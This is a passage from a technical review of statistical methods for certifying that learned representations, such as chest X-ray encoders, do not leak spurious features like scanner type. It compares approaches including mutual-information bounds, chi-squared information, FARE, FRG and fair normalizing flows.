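The proof also uses two distributions that look alike. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so it is enough to show that a lower bound on entropy cannot be large. McAllester and Stratos take a distribution with a long tail of rare values and replace the tail with a limited number of equally rare ones. The new distribution has a fixed multiple of N² values in total, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of that number. A sample will probably not contain any of the rare values twice, and then its pattern of repeats cannot show which distribution it came from. The procedure has to return a small number for the new distribution, so it returns a small number for the original too.

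This result contradicted a theorem in the paper that introduced the mutual information neural estimator. Under that theorem, a moderate number of samples would give an accurate value, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. The estimator averages e^T over shuffled pairs, where T is the neural network's output, and pairs too rare to appear in the sample can dominate the true average.

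The ceiling hardly matters for leakage, because scanner type contains at most 0.69 nats, far below 2 ln N + 5. More importantly, the ceiling applies to lower bounds, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Proving that leakage exists is easy, since a probe that succeeds on fresh data proves it. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extended the theorem to other measures of dependence. For total variation, the ceiling is almost the largest value that the measure can take.

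The cross-entropy of a probe or an adversary gives only a lower bound on leakage. An upper bound requires a lower bound on H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the spurious feature S that remains once the representation Z is known. The auditor cannot establish one from a finite sample, because the sample cannot rule out a population in which H(S|Z) is zero.

### Chi-squared information

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021) claim in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that a finite sample can certify the demographic parity of a representation if and only if the encoder guarantees that the chi-squared mutual information is finite.

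Gitiaux and Rangwala consider the case where S has two values and an auditor may use any procedure that learns a classifier of S from n labelled cases. The auditor's score is the demographic parity distance of that classifier over the whole population, so it cannot exceed D. If the score were always within ε of D, the score plus ε would bound D from above. They therefore study the gap between D and the score in the worst-case population.

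Chi-squared mutual information is

I_χ²(X;Z) = average of (p(z|x)/p(z) − 1)²

where the average is over x and z drawn independently. Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. But it squares the deviation instead of taking a logarithm, so it gives much more weight to representations that are rare overall and common for a particular input.

If a noise-free encoder's representation Z can take K different values, I_χ²(X;Z) is K − 1, however common or rare each value is. For a given X-ray, the average over z is 1/P(z) − 1, where P(z) is the share of patients with the same representation. Averaging 1/P(z) over patients gives K, because each of the K values contributes P(z) × 1/P(z) = 1.

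Ordinary mutual information is never more than ln(1 + I_χ²), so a limit on the chi-squared version also limits the ordinary one, but not the other way around.

The necessary condition applies to noise-free encoders. For any auditor, there is a population in which the average gap is at least

(1 − 1/I_χ²(X;Z))ⁿ

Gitiaux and Rangwala's proof generalises the second population above. Each of K equally common X-rays has its own representation, and a coin toss has fixed the scanner for each. The auditor knows the scanner for every representation in the sample and can only guess for the others. The gap is the probability that a new patient's representation is missing from a sample of n, which is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. Gitiaux and Rangwala conjecture that the result also holds for noisy encoders but have not proved it.

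| Number of possible representations | Ordinary information when all are equally common | Average gap with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | below 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.99 |

With 10,000 cases, the gap stays below 0.01 only if the encoder has at most about 2,170 different outputs. An encoder restricted to a fixed, fairly small number of outputs, called a finite code, therefore avoids this obstacle.

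The result is much worse for an injective encoder, which never gives two different inputs the same representation. If the inputs are continuous, K can be arbitrarily large, so the gap can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any sample size. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to help in practice. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

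### Why a bottleneck on I(X;Z) is not enough

Information bottleneck methods limit ordinary mutual information, but Gitiaux and Rangwala show by counterexample that a finite I(X;Z) is not sufficient for a finite sample to certify an encoder. In their example, X is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The encoder outputs 1 when X is between 1/2 and 1, 2 when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on, so output i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)). For each output, a coin toss made in advance fixes the value of S.

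The encoder has infinitely many outputs, so I_χ²(X;Z) is infinite, but I(X;Z) is only about 2.05 nats, or 3 bits, because most of the outputs are very rare. Z determines S, so D is 1, yet Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that every auditor's expected score is zero.

That conclusion is too strong. Half the population has output 1 and a sixth has output 2, so an auditor soon learns which value of S goes with each. The outputs missing from a sample of n cases account for roughly 0.89/√n of the population, which is 0.9% for 10,000 cases. An auditor who remembers the value of S for every output in that sample would score about 0.99.

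The counterexample works if the population can change. Suppose we apply the same encoder to a population where a million of its outputs are equally common. I(X;Z) is then still finite, at 19.9 bits, but the average gap with 10,000 cases is 0.99.

A tighter bottleneck would not necessarily help. Consider an encoder that outputs a blank for 55% of X-rays and one of a million equally common codes for the rest. Each code belongs to one scanner, again by coin toss, while the blanks are equally common on both. This encoder has:

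- **Information about the input:** I(X;Z) is just under 10 bits, the low end of the range in which Alemi and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits.
- **True leakage:** D is 0.45, so the best possible predictor of the scanner has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%.
- **What an auditor can find:** a sample of 10,000 patients contains about 4,500 of the million codes, which gives an expected score of about 0.002.

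At the levels of I(X;Z) that useful encoders need, a bottleneck therefore neither rules out a large leak nor makes one detectable.

### Adding noise to the representation

The sufficient condition covers noisy encoders too. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that some auditor achieves an average gap of at most

2 × (√(I₀/n₀) + √(I₁/n₁))

in every population, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of sampled patients on each scanner, and I₀ and I₁ are the values of I_χ²(X;Z) among patients on each. If both are finite, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

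The auditor can achieve this without a neural network. A noisy encoder turns each X-ray into a known distribution over Z. The auditor averages these distributions over the sampled patients on the portable scanner, does the same for the fixed scanner, and predicts "portable" wherever the portable average is higher. When the distributions for different X-rays overlap, each sampled patient provides information about patients outside the sample.

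Neural encoders do not usually come with a finite I_χ²(X;Z), so Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the representation. They also assume that no representation is longer than some limit R, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. With r = R/σ, their bound on the average gap becomes

2 × exp(r²/2) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The appendix and the theorem give different constants for the chi-squared information, but the final bound holds. Measuring the error in each averaged distribution relative to noise centred at zero gives an expected squared error of at most exp(r²)/n for n patients, which leads to a bound half as large as the published one.

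The exponential makes the result very sensitive to r. The last column of the table gives the highest balanced accuracy that any classifier built on the noisy representation could reach on any yes-or-no task. This maximum applies to two groups whose representations lie at opposite ends of the permitted range.

| Ratio r | Bound on the gap with 10,000 cases per scanner | Cases per scanner for a bound of 0.05 | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
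|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 17,000 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 350,000 | 98% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 52 million | 99.9% |

With 10,000 cases per scanner, the bound at r = 3 is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. At r = 1 the bound is useful, but the noise also limits the accuracy of diagnosing the disease to 84%. The bound does not depend on how many numbers the representation contains, but the representation's length usually does. If Z consists of 512 numbers between −1 and 1, its length can reach 22.6, and r = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 22.6 on each number.

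The bound can also be very pessimistic. The earlier encoder outputs a random whole number from 0 to 9,999 and adds a half when the scanner is portable. Its r is nearly 10,000, which makes the bound meaningless, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs the fractional part and removes almost all of the leakage.

The bound limits an average over samples, so it needs a confidence level before it can serve as a certificate. A standard concentration inequality can supply one, because replacing one patient changes the averaged distributions only slightly. For 95% confidence with 10,000 cases per scanner, the inequality adds about 0.07, which raises the limit at r = 1 from 0.07 to about 0.14. The auditor must compute the score from fresh cases or simulation and add this limit to it. The developer must finish training the encoder before the auditor draws the sample, and the noise must stay on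 when people use the encoder.

### What the noise did in practice

Gitiaux and Rangwala compared their method with two kinds of adversarial training on two artificial datasets. The first contains points on two rolled-up surfaces, and S is the surface each point lies on. The second contains simple black-and-white pictures, and S is the shape shown. After training, they fitted new classifiers to fresh representations and compared the classifiers' demographic parity distance with the auditor's estimate. The results are medians of 100 simulations.

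| Method | Surfaces, auditor | Surfaces, new classifier | Shapes, auditor | Shapes, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Adversary with absolute-error loss | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The adversaries' estimates showed almost no leakage from representations that leaked heavily. With noise, the estimates were much closer to what the new classifiers achieved. They were still too low by 0.05 and 0.06, so the estimate alone was not an upper bound at these settings. With more noise, the estimates for the surfaces exceeded the distance achieved by every classifier the researchers tried. The noise raised the error in reconstructing the input on the surfaces to 1.19, compared with 0.09 and 0.02 for the adversaries. On the shapes, all three methods had the same reconstruction error.

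They also predicted income from the census data with noise of standard deviation 0.015 and found no large loss of accuracy for a given level of fairness. With noise this small and 10,000 cases per group, the theorem would be informative only if no representation were longer than about 0.04. In practice, they chose the noise so that the estimates on training and test data were similar, which is a sensible check for overfitting but does not replace the bound.

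### When the label is continuous

A second difficulty is that conditional invariance is harder to test when Y is continuous. If Y is disease status, an auditor can split the patients into two groups and test for dependence within each, for example by shuffling the scanner labels within each group. But if Y is a measurement such as lung capacity, no two patients have exactly the same value, so the auditor has no groups of patients with the same Y in which to shuffle labels.

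Shah and Peters proved a severe limit on conditional independence tests in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Suppose a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time in every continuous population where two variables are independent given a third. Then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time in any continuous population where they are dependent given the third, so it is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

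In a version of the opening example, Z reveals the scanner among patients with similar lung capacity. In a second population, the exact lung capacity, to many decimal places, determines the scanner through an unknown table of random entries. Conditional invariance holds in this second population because Z adds nothing about the scanner once the exact capacity is known. But the table can give the same mix of scanners as the first population in every range of capacity, and Z can depend on the scanner and the approximate capacity just as before. The two populations then look the same in any sample where no two patients share an exact capacity.

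The theorem concerns detecting leakage, which is normally easier than proving its absence. With a continuous label, an auditor who makes no assumptions can therefore prove neither that conditional leakage exists nor that it is absent. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which predicts the representation and the spurious feature from the label and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is reliable only if the predictions are accurate enough, and it can miss dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

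### How many cases finite variables need

When all the variables have finitely many values, the question becomes one of sample size. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, ask how many samples are needed to distinguish exact independence from mutual information of at least ε. Either answer is acceptable for values in between. If Z has K values and S has k, with K ≥ k, the number is the smaller of

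K^(3/4) × k^(1/4)/ε and K^(2/3) × k^(1/3)/ε^(4/3)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Seyfried and colleagues prove that no test can do much better.

Passing a test of this kind supports an upper bound of ε on the leakage, because an encoder that leaked ε or more would probably have failed. The test has to give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it can raise that probability. To guarantee D ≤ 0.10 for two equally common scanners, ε has to be 0.005 nats. The formula then gives 42,000 cases for 1,000 possible representations and 7.5 million cases for 1,000,000. It omits constant factors, so these figures are unreliable as requirements, but they do show how the sample grows with the number of representations. A thousandfold increase in that number multiplies the sample by nearly 180.

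For conditional mutual information, Seyfried and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of cases required. They conjecture that this bound is the best possible and prove it in some settings. With 1,000 representations and a label with two values, the bound is only about 1.7 times the unconditional one for the same small ε. The stricter threshold has a larger effect. At the invented hospital, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.10 within each disease group requires ε = 0.0005 nats, which gives a bound of about 710,000 cases. The bound grows without limit as the number of label values increases, which fits the result for continuous labels.

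When the variables take finitely many values, an auditor can also estimate the leakage instead of testing whether it is zero. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives intervals that hold for every distribution on a given finite set of values.

### What current estimators achieve

A finite sample cannot certify an ordinary continuous encoder, even though estimators of mutual information have improved considerably and some now come with intervals or error bounds.

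*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested nearest-neighbour methods, neural lower bounds and estimators based on generative models. The test data included real images paired so that the true mutual information was known. Each class of method beat all the others in some settings. The remaining barriers the paper lists include numerical instability, high variance, sensitivity to small amounts of added noise, and a required sample size that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. That last barrier is not a concern for scanner type.

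Some newer methods estimate mutual information with generative models. *InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) constructs two random processes, one from real pairs of the two variables and one from pairs in which the two are drawn independently. The mutual information is proportional to the average squared difference between the directions in which the processes move. This formula is exact, and the paper calls the estimator unbiased, but neural networks have to learn both directions. If they learned the same direction for both processes, the estimate would be zero, whatever the true value. The method performed well on images and on representations from a protein language model, but it gives an estimate, not an upper bound.

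*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict mutual information directly from a sample. The training data were 625,000 artificial datasets whose mutual information was known, each with 10 to 500 cases and 2 to 32 dimensions. The network was more accurate than the standard methods tested alongside it, particularly for small samples. A second version returns intervals, which were well calibrated and more reliable than those from resampling the data.

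Calibration here means that, across many test distributions, the intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. A certificate needs that property for the particular encoder being examined. Gritsai and colleagues acknowledge giving up universal guarantees, and they supply a check that warns when data differ greatly from the training data. An encoder that hides the scanner in an unusual code might not trigger this check, because the sample could look as if the representation and the scanner were independent.

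The closest result to a certificate is in Li (2026), *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*. The method fits two probability models to N training cases, one for the overall distribution of a variable and one for its distribution given the other. It then averages the logarithm of their ratio over M separate cases. For fixed models, the expected error is exactly the divergence of the overall model from the truth minus that of the conditional model, so the estimate can be too high or too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

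C × √(2 ln(6/δ)/M) + e₁ + e₂

where C limits how widely the log-ratio varies, and e₁ and e₂ are limits on the errors of the two models. This bound works in both directions, so adding it to the estimate would give an upper bound on leakage.

The difficulty is getting e₁ and e₂ to shrink at a known rate. To achieve this, Li assumes that the conditional density stays between two positive constants, that the model class contains the true distribution, and that the density is smooth to an order greater than half the total number of dimensions. For a representation of 512 numbers, the density must have at least 256 orders of derivatives. The limits also contain constants that depend on the density's actual smoothness, which the auditor does not know.

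These assumptions exclude populations in which neighbouring representations belong to different scanners at random. A hospital that accepts the assumptions for an ordinary encoder cannot verify them from its sample. If the developer adds Gaussian noise of a known size, the encoder's design creates the overlap between representations, and the auditor can calculate how much that overlap helps.

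## Certificates that can be computed, and how tight they are

If an encoder can output only a fixed number of values, an auditor can count how often each value occurs on each scanner. Jovanović and colleagues built their method, FARE, on this idea. Its certificate is loose when the encoder can output many values or the auditor has few cases.

### Five requirements

FARE is meant to meet the five requirements from the first section. Its bound should hold with high probability, for a finite sample, for any population and for any downstream classifier, and it should be below 1 on real data. According to Jovanović and colleagues, no earlier method meets all five. They rule out the bounds already discussed, one that assumes the data are a mixture of Gaussians, and others that cover only kernel models or only classifiers whose output changes slowly with their input.

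### How FARE works

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts cases into leaves through a series of yes-or-no tests. All cases in a leaf get the same representation, or code. In a six-leaf tree trained on US census data, one leaf contains everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science.

The tree picks the questions that minimise

(1 − γ) × G(Y) + γ × (0.5 − G(S))

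where G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), and p is the share of a leaf's cases that have one of two values. G(Y) is low when most cases in a leaf share a label, and G(S) is high when the leaf mixes the two groups evenly. The weight γ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance.

This training reduces leakage, but the proof comes from counting codes afterwards. The best possible predictor of S chooses, for each code, the group in which that code is more common. Its balanced accuracy is

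Σᵢ P(zᵢ) × max( P(S=0|zᵢ)/(2P(S=0)), P(S=1|zᵢ)/(2P(S=1)) )

FARE puts a limit on each unknown part of this formula, with a total error risk of 5%:

1. It estimates the overall share of each group from the training set and computes exact binomial confidence limits, with an error risk of 0.5%. The training set is acceptable here because the group shares do not depend on the encoder.
2. On a validation set that played no part in training, it computes an upper limit on each group's share within each code. This limit is the largest share that would still produce a count as low as the observed one with a permitted probability. The total risk for this step is 4%, divided equally among all the limits.
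3. It inserts these limits into the formula, which gives a limit tᵢ on the maximum for each code.
4. It averages tᵢ over a test set of n cases and adds (b − a) × √(ln(200)/(2n)), where a and b are the smallest and largest tᵢ. This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers can stray from its true value. The error risk is again 0.5%.
5. If the result is B, the certificate is 2B − 1.

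The procedure works for any finite code, not just trees. When Jovanović and colleagues used k-means clustering with 2 to 500 clusters, both the measured and the certified distances were much worse, because the clustering ignored S. A developer with a chest X-ray encoder could similarly round each representation to the nearest of a fixed number of points. The certificate would cover only the rounded code, so it would not apply if the developer also released the original representations.

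### Results on real data

On the Health dataset, the task was to predict a patient's Charlson Comorbidity Index, and S was whether the patient was older or younger than 60. The representation described in the first section had a measured parity distance of 26.2% and a certificate of 39.1%. A small neural network using this representation predicted the index with 79.3% accuracy. The certificate means that no classifier can identify the age group from the representation with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. The 24 other classifiers that stayed below this limit included larger neural networks, logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Since one classifier reached a parity distance of 26.2%, the certificate is at most 13 percentage points too high, apart from sampling error.

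Allowing more leaves makes the encoder more accurate but loosens the certificate. Jovanović and colleagues measured this tradeoff in several settings, and the table shows two of them. They reserved half the training data for certification in the setting that gave the most weight to fairness, and a tenth in the one that gave the most weight to accuracy.

| Maximum leaves | Fair setting, accuracy | Fair setting, measured distance | Fair setting, certificate | Accurate setting, accuracy | Accurate setting, measured distance | Accurate setting, certificate |
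|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the accurate setting, raising the number of leaves from 3 to 50 increased accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the certificate, while the measured distance fell. Some of the certificate's increase may be real leakage that the tested classifier did not use, and some comes from wider confidence limits, but the experiment does not separate the two.

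The certificates were less informative when the representations were used for new tasks. Jovanović and colleagues used representations of the Health data to predict five groups of medical conditions that were not used in training. For each method, they reported the most accurate result with a measured distance of at most 0.20 and the most accurate with a distance of at most 0.05. The table compares FARE with the best of three methods that give no practical certificate.

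| Condition group | Certificate at 0.20 | FARE accuracy at 0.20 | Best other accuracy at 0.20 | Certificate at 0.05 | FARE accuracy at 0.05 | Best other accuracy at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 0.73 | 79.3% | 79.8% | 0.57 | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| NEUMENT | 0.72 | 73.2% | 76.6% | 0.43 | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.55 | 74.4% | 78.3% | 0.12 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| METAB3 | 0.48 | 69.8% | 75.0% | 0.12 | 66.1% | 65.3% |
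| MSC2A3 | 0.48 | 67.4% | 73.0% | 0.12 | 63.0% | No method qualified |

A certificate of 0.73 may be tight even when the measured distance is below 0.20. A classifier that predicts a condition may need little information about age, but the certificate must also cover a classifier that uses the same representation to predict age itself.

### An example with 20,000 X-rays

To see how loose a certificate can be when nothing leaks, suppose an encoder has ten equally common codes, half the patients are on each scanner, and every code is equally common on both. The auditor knows the scanner shares and uses 20,000 held-out X-rays for step 2. In the most favourable sample, each code occurs 1,000 times on each scanner.

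Each of the 20 limits has an error risk of 0.04/20, or 0.2%. The exact upper limit on either scanner's share is then 53.24%. Because tᵢ is the same for every code, Hoeffding's inequality adds nothing to the certificate, which is 2 × 0.5324 − 1, or about 0.065.

With 100 codes, each occurs only 200 times and the permitted risk falls to 0.02% per limit. The upper limit rises to 62.5% and the certificate to 0.25. If the auditor has to estimate the scanner shares from another 20,000 images, the two certificates become about 0.09 and 0.28.

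Real samples are rarely so even, and with known scanner shares, chance differences between the counts would typically raise the certificates to about 0.08 for 10 codes and 0.30 for 100. A developer whose 100-code encoder leaks nothing about the scanner could therefore certify only that no classifier identifies the scanner with balanced accuracy above 65%. Under FARE's formulas, a certificate of 0.10 would require about 8,500 images for 10 codes and 127,000 for 100, even if the counts were perfectly balanced.

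### Why the certificate can be tighter

Much of this looseness comes from computing a separate limit for every code. The auditor can avoid it by comparing the observed frequencies directly. Let D be the true total variation distance between the scanners and D̂ the distance between the frequencies in the sample. The argument has three steps:

1. Some set A of codes achieves the true distance, so D = P₁(A) − P₀(A). The auditor does not know A, but A does not depend on the sample.
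2. D̂ is the largest difference in observed frequency over all sets of codes. It is therefore at least as large as the observed difference for A.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed difference for this one set can fall below D.

With 95% confidence, therefore,

D ≤ D̂ + √( ½ × ln(20) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of images from each scanner. For 10,000 images from each, the square root is 0.017 however many codes there are. The number of codes matters only because chance differences make D̂ positive even when D is zero. They add about 0.017 for 10 codes and 0.056 for 100, so typical certificates are 0.03 and 0.07.

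This bound holds without assumptions about the population or the downstream classifier, as long as the developer finishes the encoder before the auditor draws the sample. It does not help with continuous encoders. If every image has its own representation, no value occurs on both scanners, so D̂ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### The cost of conditional invariance

A conditional certificate compares the scanners among patients with the same disease status. At the first hypothetical hospital, where scanner and disease match in 95% of cases, a random sample of 20,000 images contains about 10,000 from patients with the disease. Only about 500 of those come from the fixed scanner, and only about 500 of the images from patients without the disease come from the portable one.

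Jovanović and colleagues obtain conditional certificates by running their procedure within each label group, with half the error risk for each. Suppose there are ten equally common codes and no leakage. Among patients with the disease, each code contains 950 images from portable scanners and 50 from fixed ones. The observed share of fixed scanners is 5%, with an exact upper limit of about 7.5%. FARE then divides this limit by twice the overall share of fixed scanners in the group, or 0.10, which gives tᵢ = 0.75 and a certificate of 0.50. Because fixed scanners are rare, the division increases the uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points tenfold. With 100 codes, each contains about five images from fixed scanners, and the certificate is vacuous.

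The table gives typical certificates for 20,000 images when the representation leaks no scanner information and the scanner shares are known. The direct comparison uses the formula above. In the conditional rows, it assigns half the error risk to each disease group.

| Guarantee | Number of codes | FARE's formulas | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Marginal | 100 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
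| Conditional | 10 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conditional | 100 | Vacuous | 0.24 |

To certify a conditional distance of 0.10 with ten codes, FARE's formulas would require about 380,000 images and the direct comparison about 27,000.

Collecting more of the rare cases helps more than enlarging the whole sample. If the auditor drew 5,000 images from each of the four combinations of scanner and disease, the total would still be 20,000, but the direct comparison would typically give 0.05 for ten codes instead of 0.12. The auditor can sample the combinations equally because conditional invariance concerns the distribution of codes within each combination, not how common the combinations are. But a hospital may have to search several years of records to find 5,000 patients with the disease who were X-rayed on the fixed scanner.

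On the Health data, Jovanović and colleagues found their conditional certificates relatively tight for less accurate encoders but increasingly loose for more accurate ones.

### Choosing the limit in advance

A FARE user trains an encoder and then learns what the certificate is. Luo and colleagues reversed this order in 2023 with FRG, short for fair representation learning with high-confidence guarantees. The user chooses a maximum parity distance ε and a failure risk δ, and the algorithm returns an encoder that meets them or reports "No Solution Found". It divides the data into two parts and works in two stages:

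- **Candidate selection** uses the first part to train an encoder. It maximises the information kept about the input, subject to a constraint that the encoder seems likely to pass the test that follows. Training evaluates this constraint repeatedly on the same data and could overfit to it, so the algorithm doubles the width of the confidence interval at this stage.
- **The fairness test** uses the second part to compute an upper confidence limit on a leakage penalty. If this limit is below the threshold that corresponds to ε, the user gets the encoder.

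When a candidate encoder fails, FRG does not try another on the same test data, because with enough attempts an encoder that leaks too much would pass by luck.

The penalty is the average divergence of the encoder's output from a fixed distribution, which is the looser of the two bounds by Song and colleagues. Luo and colleagues rejected the tighter bound by Gupta and colleagues because its estimates of leakage tended to be too low in practice. They attribute this to using the same data for estimates that should be independent.

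On the Adult census data, they asked for a parity distance of at most 0.2 with 90% confidence, which required keeping the penalty below 0.0044 nats. Every run returned an encoder, and fewer than 10% broke the limit. However, keeping the penalty that low left the encoder with very little information about the input. The measured parity distance was close to zero, and income predictions were relatively poor.

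Luo and colleagues therefore tested a practical version that allows a larger penalty. They ran an earlier method with many settings, found encoders whose measured parity distance was just below ε, and set the limit to one of the smaller penalties among them. For ε = 0.08 on Adult, this raised the limit from about 0.0007 nats to 0.32 nats. They acknowledge that the change removes the formal guarantee on parity distance. For example, an encoder that revealed gender for a random half of the people would leak slightly less than 0.32 nats but could have a parity distance of up to 0.5.

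They also tried the practical version on UTK-Face, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, with ethnicity in five groups as S. The threshold was 1.18 nats, which rules out little because 1.45 nats are enough to identify the ethnic group completely. The measured results were still encouraging. When a small neural network predicted gender or age, at most 10% of runs exceeded a parity distance of 0.08.

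### What the t-test assumes

Both versions compute their confidence limits with Student's t-test, which treats the average of the estimates as approximately normal. This is usually reasonable for large samples, but it can fail when a few rare cases account for most of the average.

Suppose the penalty is 10 nats for one image in 2,000 and zero for all others. The average is 0.005 nats, above the threshold of 0.0044. A test set of 1,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare images. The sample average and variance would then both be zero, and the encoder would pass the t-test. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, but it requires the penalty to have a known maximum, and this penalty has none unless the developer restricts the encoder's output.

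### Replacing the penalty with an adversary

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the leakage penalty with a trained adversary. After candidate selection, they train a classifier to predict S from the candidate's representations. They then run the classifier on the test data and compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The encoder passes if the whole interval lies within ε of zero.

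The proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible predictor, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only approximate this predictor. Without the assumption, the interval bounds only the adversary's own parity distance. For example, the earlier encoder hides the scanner in the fractional part of a random number, and an adversary that did not use the fraction would do no better than guessing. With 1,000 pairs of test images, the 90% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.04, so the encoder would probably pass at ε = 0.08 although its true distance is 1.

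The t-test is less of a problem in this version, because each pair of predictions differs by −1, 0 or 1. Replacing it with Hoeffding's inequality would remove the normality assumption and, with 1,000 pairs, at most double the width of the interval in this example. The assumption about the adversary is needed whichever test is used.

In experiments on Adult, on a larger census dataset, and on Health, this time with gender as S, the method kept the parity distance within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

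FARE also met the limits, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the chosen ε, and FRG tended to predict more accurately. Luo and colleagues describe FRG's bounds as tighter. The two methods' bounds are not equivalent, though, because FARE's holds for every classifier, and FRG's does so only if the trained adversary is the best possible one.

### Fair normalizing flows

Another way to find the best possible predictor is to design an encoder that lets us calculate it. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) train a separate normalizing flow for each group. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can be run backwards, because each output corresponds to exactly one input. Since each group has its own flow, the encoder needs to know S for every case.

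If pₛ(x) is the density of the input on scanner s, and the flow fₛ turns x into z, then

log p(z|s) = log pₛ(x) + log |det(dx/dz)|

The last term measures how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around x. When both densities are known, the best predictor outputs the scanner with the higher density at z. The developer can apply this predictor to 10,000 samples from each group and use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate its parity distance to within about 0.03, with 95% confidence.

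Nobody knows pₛ(x) for real data, so a calculated distance can be wrong. Suppose image brightness follows a standard normal distribution on the fixed scanner, and the portable scanner adds a constant to it. A developer who estimates the constant as 1 would subtract 1 from the brightness of every image from the portable scanner and calculate a distance of zero. If the true constant is 1.2, the distance is actually 0.08.

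Balunović and colleagues prove that the error is at most ε if each estimated density is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true one, but they add that the exact constants are often intractable. Jovanović and colleagues object that guaranteeing the accuracy of a density estimate generally requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the density can change. The argument about encoders that give every image its own representation applies here too, since a finite sample cannot rule out a true density with much finer detail than the estimate.

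The bound still held on Adult. The table compares flows to three adversarial training methods. For those three methods, it gives the accuracy of adversaries like those used in training and of stronger ones that Balunović and colleagues tried afterwards.

| Method | Task accuracy | Training adversary | Stronger adversary | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
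| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

For the flows, the limit was only 1.5 points above the accuracy of the adversary Balunović and colleagues trained. This suggests the density estimate was good enough on Adult, although a better adversary might still exceed the limit. They made the task easier by converting continuous features to categories and dropping uninformative ones. They warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data.

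### How tight the published bounds are

The table lists each bound next to the distance that a real classifier reached. The datasets, tasks and downstream classifiers differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Assumption needed to cover every classifier | Bound on parity distance | Measured parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, Health | None beyond a random sample | 0.39 | 0.26 |
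| FRG 2023, strict version, Adult | The t-test's normal approximation holds | 0.20 | Close to 0 |
| FRG 2025, Adult | The adversary is the best possible and the t-test is valid | Chosen limits from 0.04 to 0.16 | Within the limit in at least 90% of runs |
| Fair normalizing flows, Adult | The estimated densities are accurate | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The flows have the smallest gap but depend on an assumption that an auditor cannot confirm from a sample. FARE's gap is wider, but an auditor can satisfy its assumption by drawing the sample properly.

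None of these four papers certifies an encoder for medical images. The Health dataset contains tabular patient records, and the experiment on faces used the version of FRG that has no formal guarantee on parity distance.

For chest X-rays, a finite code looks like the most practical option when the encoder serves a single diagnosis. A ten-level risk score needs only ten codes, and a few thousand held-out images could certify its marginal leakage by direct comparison. A general-purpose encoder would need many more codes to be useful for diagnoses its developer has not anticipated, and the sample required for certification would grow with the number of codes.

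## Finding shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Each certificate in the previous section covers one named feature, and computing it requires that feature's value for every image in the sample. So somebody has to list the possible shortcuts before a hospital can certify anything.

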